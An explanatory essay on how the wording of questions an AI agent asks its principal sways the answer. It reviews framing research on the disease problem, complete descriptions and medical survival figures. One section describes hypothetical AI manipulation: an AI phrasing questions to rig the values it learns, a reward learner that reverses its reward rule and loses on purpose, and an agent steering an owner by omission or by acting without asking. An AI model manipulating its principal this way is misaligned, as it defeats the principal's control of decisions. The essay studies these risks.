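# Reducing framing effects in the questions an AI puts to its principal

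## How the wording of a question moves the answer, and what a remedy must do

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as running code, sending messages or moving files, for a person or group called its principal. When the agent faces a choice it should not make alone, it asks the principal, and the answer counts as the principal's decision. But the agent wrote the question, and people often choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

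Suppose an agent looks after a shop's database, and the disk that holds 600 customer records is failing. The agent has time for one of two repairs. Plan A recovers 200 records for certain. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 600 and otherwise recovers none. The agent can put this to the shop's owner in at least two ways:

- **Gain wording:** Plan A recovers 200 records. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 600 and a two-in-three chance of recovering none.
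- **Loss wording:** Plan A loses 400 records. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 600.

Both versions are true, and they describe the same two plans. On average each plan recovers 200 records.

### The disease problem

The example copies a problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), but replaces lives with records. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people and had two programs to choose from. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another group in terms of deaths.

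| Wording | Sure program | Risky program | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The share of students choosing the sure program fell by 50 percentage points from one wording to the other. Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment could not identify which students would have switched. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of students like these would choose differently under the other wording.

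Later experiments have mostly found a smaller shift in the same direction. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, cites a joint replication by 36 research teams that found an effect 53% to 67% of the original size. In autumn 2020, Gaines surveyed 1,000 Americans with the coronavirus as the disease and found a difference of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. His gain wording happened to repeat the total of 600, which made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as the 36 teams had, though none matched the 1981 result.

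The effect also persists when people see both versions. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the same people answered under each wording in turn. Among the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, 71% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording, and about a fifth switched options. An agent therefore could not count on changing its owner's choice by using a loss wording, but across many owners it could expect to change a fair number of choices.

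Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh risky options by judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The wording sets that point, since "saved" leads readers to start from 600 deaths and "die" leads them to start from none. A value function *v* gives each gain or loss a subjective value. It flattens as the amounts grow, so the step from 0 to 200 lives feels larger than the step from 400 to 600, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Because of the flattening, *v*(200) is more than a third of *v*(600), so people prefer the sure program when the outcomes are gains. When the outcomes are losses, *v*(−400) is worse than two-thirds of *v*(−600), so they prefer the gamble. If a square root is used as a rough approximation of the curve, saving 200 people is worth 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, while 400 certain deaths count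 as −20 and the gamble as −16.3. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which understate moderate and high probabilities. This makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening, which also favors the sure program for gains and the gamble for losses.

The theory predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that the theory does not account for error. Read literally, it implies that everyone takes the sure gain and everyone gambles on the loss, but roughly a quarter of the students chose otherwise. The theory also doesn't specify how readers interpret the unstated part of the sure option, since "200 people will be saved" mentions only 200 of the 600 people. DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched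 and complete* that stating what happens to the other 400 shrinks the effect but does not remove it.

### What the questioner controls

The choice between "recovers" and "loses" is a small part of what the agent decides when it asks a question. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) write in *The Psychology of Framing* that anyone who sends a message has to choose what to say, what to leave out and how to say it. When an agent asks a question, these choices give it four powers.

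- **The wording.** Much slighter changes than "saved" and "die" can matter. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that girls do just as well as boys at math, and came away thinking that boys had more natural talent for it. Swapping the two words swapped the conclusion. The sentence "girls and boys do equally well at math" removed the bias.
- **The order of the options.** The agent has to list one plan first. A change in choice caused by an option's position in a list is an order effect, and it can add to a framing effect: DeKay notes that putting the sure option first sometimes makes the framing effect larger.
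- **The evidence shown.** The agent might mention that the 200 recoverable records belong to the shop's newest customers, and leave out that an old backup holds most of them anyway. It need not write a false sentence to do this.
- **Whether to ask at all.** An agent that treats the repair as routine maintenance can run plan B and report the result afterwards.

Agents already use these powers many times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million completed turns of work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were requests for approval. Claude sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary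 questions.

An agent could slant a question by accident, by using the first phrasing it thinks of. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI that learns human values by asking people about them might also have a reason to slant its questions. In his example, the AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. People answer "cake" to dull questions, but the AI can also phrase a question so seductively that they answer "death". If the AI assumes that people are rational, it needs a set of values that explains both answers. It can conclude that people value cake if it asked the dull question and death if it asked the seductive one. If death is easier to supply, the AI asks the seductive question and then supplies death, which people want according to its model.

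Telling the AI that asking a question is a special kind of act does not help, because a spoken question is a pattern of vibrations in the air, and a set of values can refer to such patterns as well as to cake. Armstrong concludes that the AI would have to know that people are irrational, recognise the seductive question as a case of this, and have sound principles for deciding how to ask.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) expresses the worry mathematically. When an agent learns its goal from people while already pursuing that goal, human feedback becomes something to optimise. In the paper's example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. If the parents agree, asking either one only reveals a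 fact, and the learning process is, in the paper's terms, "uninfluenceable". If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the process is "riggable", because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Let *e*(*h*) be the average goal that the agent has learned after a history *h* of actions and observations. The learning process is formally unriggable if the expected value of *e*(*h*), Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow, and if this holds from any point in the history onward. The child with disagreeing parents fails this test, because asking the mother always yields the banker's goal and asking the father always yields the doctor's. An agent also fails if it knows that its owner would take plan A under the gain wording and plan B under the loss wording, and one plan suits the agent better.

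Passing the test is not enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and normally it earns its reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. Either way, there is an even chance that the goal is a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A procedure can therefore be balanced on average and still allow manipulation in each case, which matters for any remedy that relies on chance. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper's experiments, which use simple learning programs in a grid world, cannot show how often a deployed assistant would act this way.

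### Four remedies and three measures

Each of the main proposals limits the questioner's freedom. A complete description states both the gain and the loss, so the owner reads that plan A recovers 200 records and loses 400. With randomized order, the plans appear in random order. Arguing the other side means having a person or a second AI oppose an answer, either as a devil's advocate who attacks the currently favoured option or as one of two advocates who debate opposite answers before a judge. With a principal-set question, the principal writes the question and the AI only answers it.

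Researchers have tested these ideas in clinics, elections, committees and laboratories, but not always with the same measures. Three measures matter for judging the results.

The most direct measure of a framing effect is the framing gap, which is the share of people choosing an option under one wording minus the share choosing it under the other. In the disease problem it is 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points. A remedy for framing effects should make this number smaller, though whether that is worth doing is disputed. Tversky and Kahneman held that people would wish their preferences not to depend on the frame. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3, and those who had done so gave it an average of 1.3. Their explanation is that a person's values may not rank the two options, in which case neither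 answer is an error. That is a fair defence of the owner who switches, but the agent's wording is still a concern, because it decides the plan when the owner has no settled preference.

Accuracy, the share of people who answer correctly, only makes sense where a correct answer exists, and for the customer records there is none. As Gaines writes, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." Other framed problems do have a correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together: one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair. Yet the popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, which is worse in either outcome than the opposite pair's 25%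 chance of winning $250 and 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw these totals, all of them chose the better pair. An agent that splits one decision into two questions could therefore get a pair of answers that its principal would immediately reject if shown the totals.

The remaining measure is cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA developed over three years and more than 40 laboratory, simulator and in-flight experiments. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. *Task load* here means how hard the work seemed to the person who did it. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes the questionnaire as the de facto method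 for measuring it.

A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. If every owner tossed a coin, about half would choose plan A under each wording and the framing gap would be close to zero, but the answers would contain no information about what the owners wanted. A forceful recommendation of plan A could also close the gap, by steering everyone the same way. Responding to the wording sometimes helps. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a doctor who mentions an 85% survival rate, rather than a 15% death rate, is often hinting that the treatment does better than the usual ones. A patient who ignored the hint would be more consistent but less well informed. They add that nobody has established a comparable hint in gain and loss wordings of risky choices like the disease problem, so their argument does little to excuse an agent whose wording changes the owner's answer about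 the records.

Accuracy can also rise without narrowing the gap between the answers to the two wordings. Two advocates may help a judge with a factual question because each has a motive to expose the other's false claims. The gain and loss wordings of the records question contain no false claim to expose. Evidence that debate helps judges find the truth therefore does not show whether it would make the owner's choice depend less on the wording.

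Effort is the easiest of the three to misread, because it can be mistaken for careful thought. An owner who fills in a long form before choosing may report a high load and still pick the same plan as before, for the same reason. A low score may mean that the question was clear, or that the owner accepted the first description on offer. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that accepting the first description can be sensible, given the mental effort it takes to look for other frames. A remedy that demands this effort is justified only if it narrows the gap or improves the answers, and an agent that asks for decisions all day will quickly exhaust its principal's patience.

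## Stating gains and losses together in the disease problem

An agent that wants to avoid slanting its question can state the gain and the loss in the same sentence. From the mid-1990s onward, most experiments that tried this on the disease problem reported that the framing effect disappeared. A much larger experiment has since found that the effect shrinks by about half but does not disappear.

### What each wording leaves out

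In the classic problem, the sure program's description mentions only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die, whereas the gamble's description always gives both the good result and the bad one. One group of students therefore compared a good result with a mixture of good and bad, while the other compared a bad result with the same mixture, so the two versions differed in more than the words "saved" and "die".

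The omission can also change how people read the numbers. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants chose between a sure option and a gamble for 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. Asked afterward how they had read the number in the sure option, 64% said "at least" 200 saved or 400 dead, 30% said "exactly", and 6% said "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to take the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other. The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. When the sure option accounted for everyone (200 saved and 400 not saved, or 400 dead and 200 not), the "at least" readings fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

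McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this explains framing effects in general, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where few people would read "a sure $200" as "$200 or more."

### Eighteen pairs of descriptions

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou give each option's description a score they call its valence. The valence is +1 if the description mentions only the good part of the option, −1 if it mentions only the bad part, and 0 if it mentions both.

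| | Good part only (+1) | Both parts (0) | Bad part only (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option, gain wording | 200 saved | 200 saved and 400 not saved | 400 not saved |
| Gamble, gain wording | 1/3 chance: 600 saved | 1/3 chance: 600 saved; 2/3 chance: none saved | 2/3 chance: none saved |
| Sure option, loss wording | 200 do not die | 200 do not die and 400 die | 400 die |
| Gamble, loss wording | 1/3 chance: none die | 1/3 chance: none die; 2/3 chance: 600 die | 2/3 chance: 600 die |

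Three descriptions of the sure option and three of the gamble make nine pairs under each wording, or 18 in all. In DeKay and Dou's model, people lean towards the gamble to the extent that its description sounds better than the description of the sure option:

*D* = valence of the gamble − valence of the sure option

The model predicts the size of the framing effect between a loss pair and a gain pair as (*D* for the loss pair − *D* for the gain pair) / 2. In the classic problem, the gamble scores 0 in both wordings. The sure option scores +1 in the gain wording, so *D* is −1, and −1 in the loss wording, so *D* is +1. The predicted effect is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, and all the other effects are measured in units of this one. If both options have complete descriptions, every score is 0 and so is the predicted effect.

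Any of the nine gain pairs can go with any of the nine loss pairs, which gives 81 possible framing effects. Their predicted sizes run from 2, twice the classic effect, to −2, which is equally large but in the opposite direction. Researchers had previously tried only a handful of the 81.

In an experiment published in 2024, DeKay and Dou tested all 18 pairs with 906 people recruited online and 521 students. Each person saw one type of pair and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The scores predicted the choices well, and the effects ranged from much larger than the classic one to clearly reversed. But even after the model accounted for the scores, the loss wording led more people to choose the gamble. With complete descriptions, for which the model predicted no effect, the effect was about half its standard size. That result came from 97 people, 59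 online and 38 students, and among the students alone it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The sure option always came first, which sometimes enlarges the effect.

### The replication

DeKay therefore ran the experiment again in spring 2024, with 1,697 American adults and the two programs in random order. The sample matched the census closely on gender, race, region and income, but had too few people without a college education. DeKay assigned 477 people to the complete descriptions, nearly five times as many as before. The table gives the share of choices for the gamble, first under the gain wording and then under the loss wording.

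| | Sure option: good part only | Sure option: both parts | Sure option: bad part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble: good part only** | 36.7% / 52.2% | 43.9% / 64.2% | 62.0% / 82.3% |
| **Gamble: both parts** | 23.8% / 25.5% | 25.0% / 34.9% | 35.2% / 47.5% |
| **Gamble: bad part only** | 11.3% / 20.7% | 17.9% / 28.3% | 20.9% / 29.6% |

In the classic version of the problem, the gamble is described completely but the sure option only in part. When the gain wording gave only the good part of the sure option, 23.8% of participants chose the gamble. When the loss wording gave only the bad part, 47.5% did, a gap of 23.7 percentage points. With complete descriptions of both options, the shares were 25.0% and 34.9%, a gap of 9.9 points. That is about two-fifths of the classic gap in percentage points, and closer to half on the log-odds scale that DeKay and Dou use. The gap for complete descriptions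 was far too large to attribute to chance, and it appeared whichever program came first and in three of the four scenarios.

The largest gap in the table occurs when the gain wording states the good part of the sure option and the bad part of the gamble, and the loss wording states the other two parts. When the options were 200 people saved and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, 11.3% chose the gamble, compared with 82.3% when the options were 400 deaths and a 1/3 chance that nobody would die. Swapping which parts each wording states reverses the effect, with 62.0% choosing the gamble under the gain wording and 20.7% under the loss wording.

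Leaving out parts of the options affected people's choices more than switching between "saved" and "die". Within the gain wording, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%, a difference of 51 points, depending on which parts were left out. Changing the wording while keeping the same parts of each option moved the share by between 2 and 20 points. An agent with a stake in the answer could therefore influence it more by choosing what to leave out than by choosing the wording, and a complete description removes most of that opportunity.

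The classic gap closed mainly under the loss wording, where completing the sure option lowered the share choosing the gamble from 47.5% to 34.9%. Under the gain wording, the share hardly changed (23.8% against 25.0%), though the classic figures come from only about 60 people per wording, so the real change may be a few points larger. With complete descriptions, most people chose the sure option under both wordings, much as they do under the ordinary gain wording. The result was neither an even split nor midway between the two classic results. An agent that wanted its principal to choose plan A, the sure option, would therefore have little reason to object to complete descriptions.

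### Why earlier experiments found nothing

DeKay lists eight earlier reports, two of them co-written by DeKay, that complete descriptions eliminated the effect. The list includes Mandel's experiment and Kühberger's 1995 experiment. Kühberger describes another case, in which Druckman (2001) told people that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Kühberger took the result as preliminary evidence that people split evenly when a description favours neither side, but noted that nobody could tell whether the two numbers or the two verbs had produced that result.

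Sample size is the most likely reason for the disagreement. The earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. In DeKay's simulations, even a study with 120 people making four choices each would detect a small effect only 20% of the time and a medium one 74% of the time. The effect DeKay found was between small and medium, so several of the earlier experiments could easily have missed it. It is less plausible that all eight missed it by chance. Most of those studies took place outside the United States, and none of the ones in the standard review recruited people online. Some used quite different materials, such as videos of balls rolling down tracks that might be blocked. The effect may be weaker in some of those settings. But a small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the difference is zero, and the one large study did find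 a difference.

### What the theories predict

Prospect theory is the hardest to reconcile with the changes in DeKay's table. It assigns a value of zero to an outcome of zero, so that outcome adds nothing to the value of the gamble. Dropping the statement that nobody is saved with a 2/3 chance, or that nobody dies with a 1/3 chance, should therefore not change the framing effect.

Kühberger and Tanner (2010) tested this with 558 people in the United States and Europe, who chose between environmental programs. With the usual descriptions, 30% took the gamble under the gain wording and 61% under the loss wording. The effect disappeared when the zero part was left out, with 52% taking the gamble under the gain wording and 48% under the loss wording. When the gamble was described only by its zero part, 23% took it under the gain wording and 78% under the loss wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues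 (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings.

Prospect theory also doesn't specify whether a reader will treat "400 people will not be saved" as a loss of 400 or as a gain that did not happen. A supporter could say that some effect remains because "saved" and "die" still set different reference points in a complete description, but this wouldn't explain why the effect shrank.

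Fuzzy-trace theory better explains what happens when the gamble's zero outcome is left out. As the psychologist Valerie Reyna and a coauthor describe it, people store both the exact wording of a choice and a fuzzy "gist" of what it means, and they rely on the gist when they decide. Under the gain wording, the gist of the sure option is that some people live, while the gist of the gamble is that either some people live or nobody does. Since "some" is better than "nobody", people prefer the sure option. Under the loss wording, the contrast is between some people dying and nobody dying, so they prefer the gamble. Removing the zero outcome removes this contrast, which explains why Kühberger and Tanner saw the framing effect disappear.

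A complete description adds a second contrast that favors the opposite option. The sure option now also mentions that some people will not be saved, which looks worse than the gamble's chance of saving people. The two contrasts cancel out, so the theory predicts no preference under either wording and hence no framing effect. It is also unclear how the theory ranks "some people will not be saved" against "no people will be saved". DeKay tried three possible rankings, and all of them fitted the choices reasonably well, but none predicted the 9.9-point gap.

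The scoring system comes from a third theory, the explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel (2015) proposed in *When Does Framing Influence Preferences, Risk Perceptions, and Risk Attitudes*. It holds that people respond to whether an option's stated outcomes are good, bad or mixed, and that they prefer a purely good description to a mixed one and a mixed one to a purely bad one. The account explains why trimming a description can enlarge or reverse the framing effect, without assuming any special attitude to risk. The original version ranked the descriptions but did not specify the distances between them, so it did not predict whether the effect should be bigger for good against bad than for good against mixed. DeKay and Dou's scores of +1, 0 and −1 supply those distances, and their version outperformed two other versions of the account and two of fuzzy-trace theory. It still predicts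 no effect whenever both wordings state the same parts, but in DeKay's table the loss wording drew more people to the gamble in all nine such comparisons, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant.

DeKay's repair starts from an idea of Kühberger and Tanner's, that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". The repaired model shrinks the force of such negations in the sure option by a factor *f*. If *V* is the old score of the sure option, the new score is

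- *fV* + (1 − *f*) under the gain wording
- *fV* − (1 − *f*) under the loss wording

The best-fitting value of *f* is 0.61. The complete sure option then scores +0.39 under the gain wording instead of 0, because "200 saved" counts for more than "400 not saved". Under the loss wording it scores −0.39, because "400 die" counts for more than "200 do not die". The complete gamble still scores 0, so *D* is −0.39 for gains and +0.39 for losses, and the predicted effect is 0.39 times the classic one. The observed ratio of the gaps was 0.42.

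Some of that agreement is automatic, because DeKay estimated *f* from the same choices and had not preregistered this version of the model. However, the same value of *f* also removed the unexplained effect from both 2024 samples. The model has not been tested on new wordings, but for now it is the best available explanation of why a complete description can still be slanted. *Framing Pragmatics* supports the general idea from a linguistic perspective, with evidence that whether the words are positive or negative explains answers to the disease problem better than reference points do.

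If the repaired model is right, the complete descriptions in these experiments were less balanced than they looked. Each used a strong word for one half of the outcome and its negation for the other. Druckman's sentence uses a strong word for each half, "saved" for the 200 and "die" for the 400. DeKay's experiment did not include that combination.

### The records question with both sides stated

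Applied to the failing disk, this suggests a question in which each plan states both results and neither result is a mere negation:

- **Plan A** recovers 200 of the 600 records and loses 400.
- **Plan B** has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 600 and losing none, and a two-in-three chance of recovering none and losing all 600.

When the agent states both numbers, the shop's owner no longer has to work out what happens to the other records. The agent can't mention the 200 recovered records and leave out the 400 lost ones, or the reverse, but it still controls much of the wording.

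The agent could, for example, give a complete description of plan A and a partial one of plan B. In DeKay's experiment, when the sure option was described completely and the wording was in terms of gains, 43.9% chose a gamble that mentioned only the chance of total success, and 17.9% chose one that mentioned only the chance of total failure. That gap of 26 points is larger than the classic framing gap. A rule that only requires the agent to state "both the benefits and the costs" of its recommended plan would still allow partial descriptions of the others, so the rule has to cover every option on the list.

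The agent also still chooses the verbs. "Recovers 200 and does not recover 400" contains the same numbers as "recovers 200 and loses 400", but judging by the repaired model, it would probably make plan A look better. Stronger words such as "rescues" or "destroys" could bias the question further. The agent also decides which half of a sentence comes first. DeKay's experiment used both orders for the complete descriptions, but always gave the two options the same order, so it could not show what happens when plan A's description ends with the good news and plan B's with the bad.

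An explanation can also change how people interpret a number. Mandel reports that when people learned that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% took "200 people will be saved" to mean at most 200. In the standard version, 58% took it to mean at least 200. If the agent adds that the spare disk has room for only 200 records, the owner may think plan A saves at most 200. If it says that the 200 records are already intact, the owner may think the plan saves at least 200. When the agent has only an estimate, it should give the likely range, because the owner will otherwise assume one.

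McKenzie and colleagues note that framing effects on risky choices also change when people read percentages of lives saved instead of numbers of lives. Both plans above fully describe how many records survive, but they leave out which customers those records belong to and what each repair costs. A fixed template could set the verbs, the order of the clauses and the form of the numbers in advance, but someone would still have to decide which consequences to include.

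### If a change of mind is not an error

The discussion so far has treated the framing gap as something to remove. McKenzie and colleagues object that two descriptions of the same facts call for the same answer only if the wording carries no information of its own and the person's preferences are complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

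The argument that frames carry information rests on how people choose their words. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held equal amounts. They were then asked to place "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table, and they tended to pick the one that had been full. Speakers use "half empty" for things that have become emptier, and listeners know this, so they can learn something about the past from the phrase that they could not learn from "half full". McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage.

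A study about basketball players shows that such hints can produce a framing effect by themselves. People valued a player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading the "made" version. A third group read the complete description, 40% made and 60% missed, with one of those guesses as background. They valued the player more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made". Everyone in this group read the same description of the player, so the difference came from the information that the original wording had implied.

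The disease problem is a harder case for this argument because it frames both programs the same way. A hint that things are going well would have to favour the sure program over the gamble. Kühberger suggests that "200 people will be saved" implies that this is more than one would expect, which would favour the sure program. This is possible, but it would need evidence that speakers use the phrase this way when choosing between a safe plan and a risky one.

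Incomplete preferences fit the records question better than indifference does. An owner who valued plans A and B exactly equally would have to prefer plan A if it improved slightly, to 201 records. A real owner might well remain undecided at 201 records, and even at 210, because the owner's values don't rank the two plans. This can happen because the values are imprecise, as when someone thinks a hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20, or because two values conflict. One consideration favours making certain that some records survive, another favours keeping the chance of losing none, and the owner has never had to decide between them. If the gain wording brings the first to mind and the loss wording the second, the owner may answer the two wordings differently without ever choosing the worse plan.

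People who have seen both versions of the disease problem disagree about whether their answers should match. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Frisch (1993) in which 69% and 47% of those who had switched their choice between versions said afterwards that the two should be treated the same. In their own experiment, reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed people's views. They mention that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), using a different method, got rather different results. An agent therefore cannot assume it knows whether its principal wants the framing gap closed.

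If McKenzie and colleagues are right, a complete description does not correct an error by the owner. There is still a reason to use one, because it presents both considerations together and, judging by DeKay's figures, reduces the agent's influence on the choice from about 24 people in a hundred to about 10. The owner's choice may still be just as arbitrary as before.

The information argument implies that a complete description can remove a useful hint. A well-meaning agent that writes "recovers 200 records" may be hinting that this is a good result for a disk in that state. If the agent gives the complete description instead, it should also say directly that the result is good, for instance by adding that similar repairs usually recover about 100 records. The owner gets the same information and can also ask where the figure came from. A dishonest agent could still invent the figure, but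 that would be a false statement someone could check, unlike a hint in the choice of verb.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent answers can harm people in cases like Tversky and Kahneman's paired choices, where most people took a sure $240 gain in one choice and gambled to avoid a sure loss in the other. Stating both the gain and the loss within each question would probably not have helped. An agent that sends its questions one at a time has to work out the combined totals for its principal.

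## Survival and mortality figures shown together to patients

A surgeon can tell patients that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 die, and the choice affects how many patients want the operation. Medical researchers have tried giving both figures, which they call a mixed frame. People who see both often choose much as if they had seen only the survival figure, but there are exceptions, which matter to anyone hoping that opposite frames cancel out.

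### Surgery or radiation

For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients would still be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

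| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the framing than clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the difference arises because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

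Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, put the overall gap at 17 points, with 75% choosing surgery when given survival figures and 58% when given mortality figures. The larger gap comes from 583 people, about half of the participants. McNeil and colleagues also varied other things, such as whether they named the treatments.

The positive wording drew people to surgery, the treatment that can kill at once, whereas in the disease problem it drew them to the safe program. The scoring of descriptions that worked well for the disease problem does not predict a gap here, because each person read the same kind of figure for both treatments. Yet the pattern is common in choices about surgery. Moxey and colleagues' review, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than mortality, close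 to the ratio of 1.46 in Tversky and Kahneman's figures. The effect was less convincing in the review's better studies and in those that examined real decisions.

McNeil, Pauker and Tversky argued in *On the Framing of Medical Decisions* (1988) that patients cannot take an active part in choosing a therapy until doctors have better methods for presenting the data and finding out what patients prefer. Adding the missing survival or mortality figure is one such method, but it is worth checking first whether readers understand the figure they already have.

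### Deaths counted twice

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people misread the mortality figures. The numbers 10, 32 and 66 are running totals, so the 32 deaths in the first year include the 10 during surgery. Someone who reads them as separate counts will get 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same sum for radiation is 101, which makes surgery look deadlier even in the long run. People are less likely to misread the survival figures this way, because the 34 patients alive after five years must be among the 68 alive after one.

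In one experiment, 90 students read the running totals, and 64.4% of those given survival figures chose surgery, compared with 22.2% of those given mortality figures. Another 90 students read a version that counted only new deaths at each stage ("22 more", then "34 more"), and the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%. With 45 students per wording, the experiment could have missed a real gap of as much as 20 points, but the drop from 42 points to about 2 is large.

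Macchi and Zulato then gave mortality figures to 430 people in three formats. Of those who read running totals, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who read figures worded as "22 more" and 59.1% of those who read the deaths in each interval. About half of the running-total readers said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% in the other two groups. Among running-total readers who chose radiation, 45.3% gave its long-term results as their reason, though these are worse than surgery's.

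Part of the gap in this problem may therefore come from an arithmetic mistake. An agent that expects a failing disk to lose 10 files today, 32 by tomorrow and 66 by Friday can prevent the mistake by writing "22 more by tomorrow" and "34 more by Friday". It can also give the number of files still intact at each stage so its principal can check the total.

### Both figures against either one

For *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding* (2002), Katrina Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues recruited 451 people who were waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia and randomly gave each person survival curves, mortality curves or both. After a practice exercise, people answered questions about points on the curves and the differences between them. They then said whether they would have preventive surgery in three scenarios with different benefits. Those who saw survival curves, with or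 without mortality curves, answered more accurately than those who saw only mortality curves. The mortality-only group was also less likely to want surgery than either of the other groups, according to *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013).

Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with first-year medical students in China and analysed 404 answers. In their version, of 100 patients who have surgery, 50 survive the treatment and 40 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 20 are alive after five years. Students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery), either choosing for themselves or advising a patient. The table shows the average answers.

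| | Survival only | Both figures | Mortality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Framing had a detectable effect only on the advice. Students who saw both figures leaned more towards surgery (3.03) than those who saw only mortality (2.16), and Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between seeing both figures and seeing only survival (3.41). This is the usual evidence that a mixed frame works like a positive one. The data fit that reading best, but they also fit a mixed frame whose effect is about halfway between the other two. The halfway point is about 2.8, and with 63 to 75 students in each group and answers this spread out, 3.03 could easily differ from it by chance.

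The wording of the combined version may have favored survival, because for the five-year results it always gave the number of dead first and ended with the number who "remain alive". The paper also has reporting errors. It reports the interaction between framing and role as significant in the abstract but as not significant in the results section.

Other experiments got different results from showing both figures. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, used the lung cancer data without naming the disease or the treatments. When they gave both survival and mortality at one month, one year and five years, patients preferred the option that people in earlier studies had preferred after seeing only mortality. When they gave both figures at six points in time, patients and physicians preferred the option that people in earlier studies had preferred after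 seeing only survival. Mazur and Hickam had no survival-only or mortality-only groups of their own, so differences between their samples and those in the earlier studies could explain some of these results. Still, the number of time points seems to have affected preferences, even though each one came with both figures.

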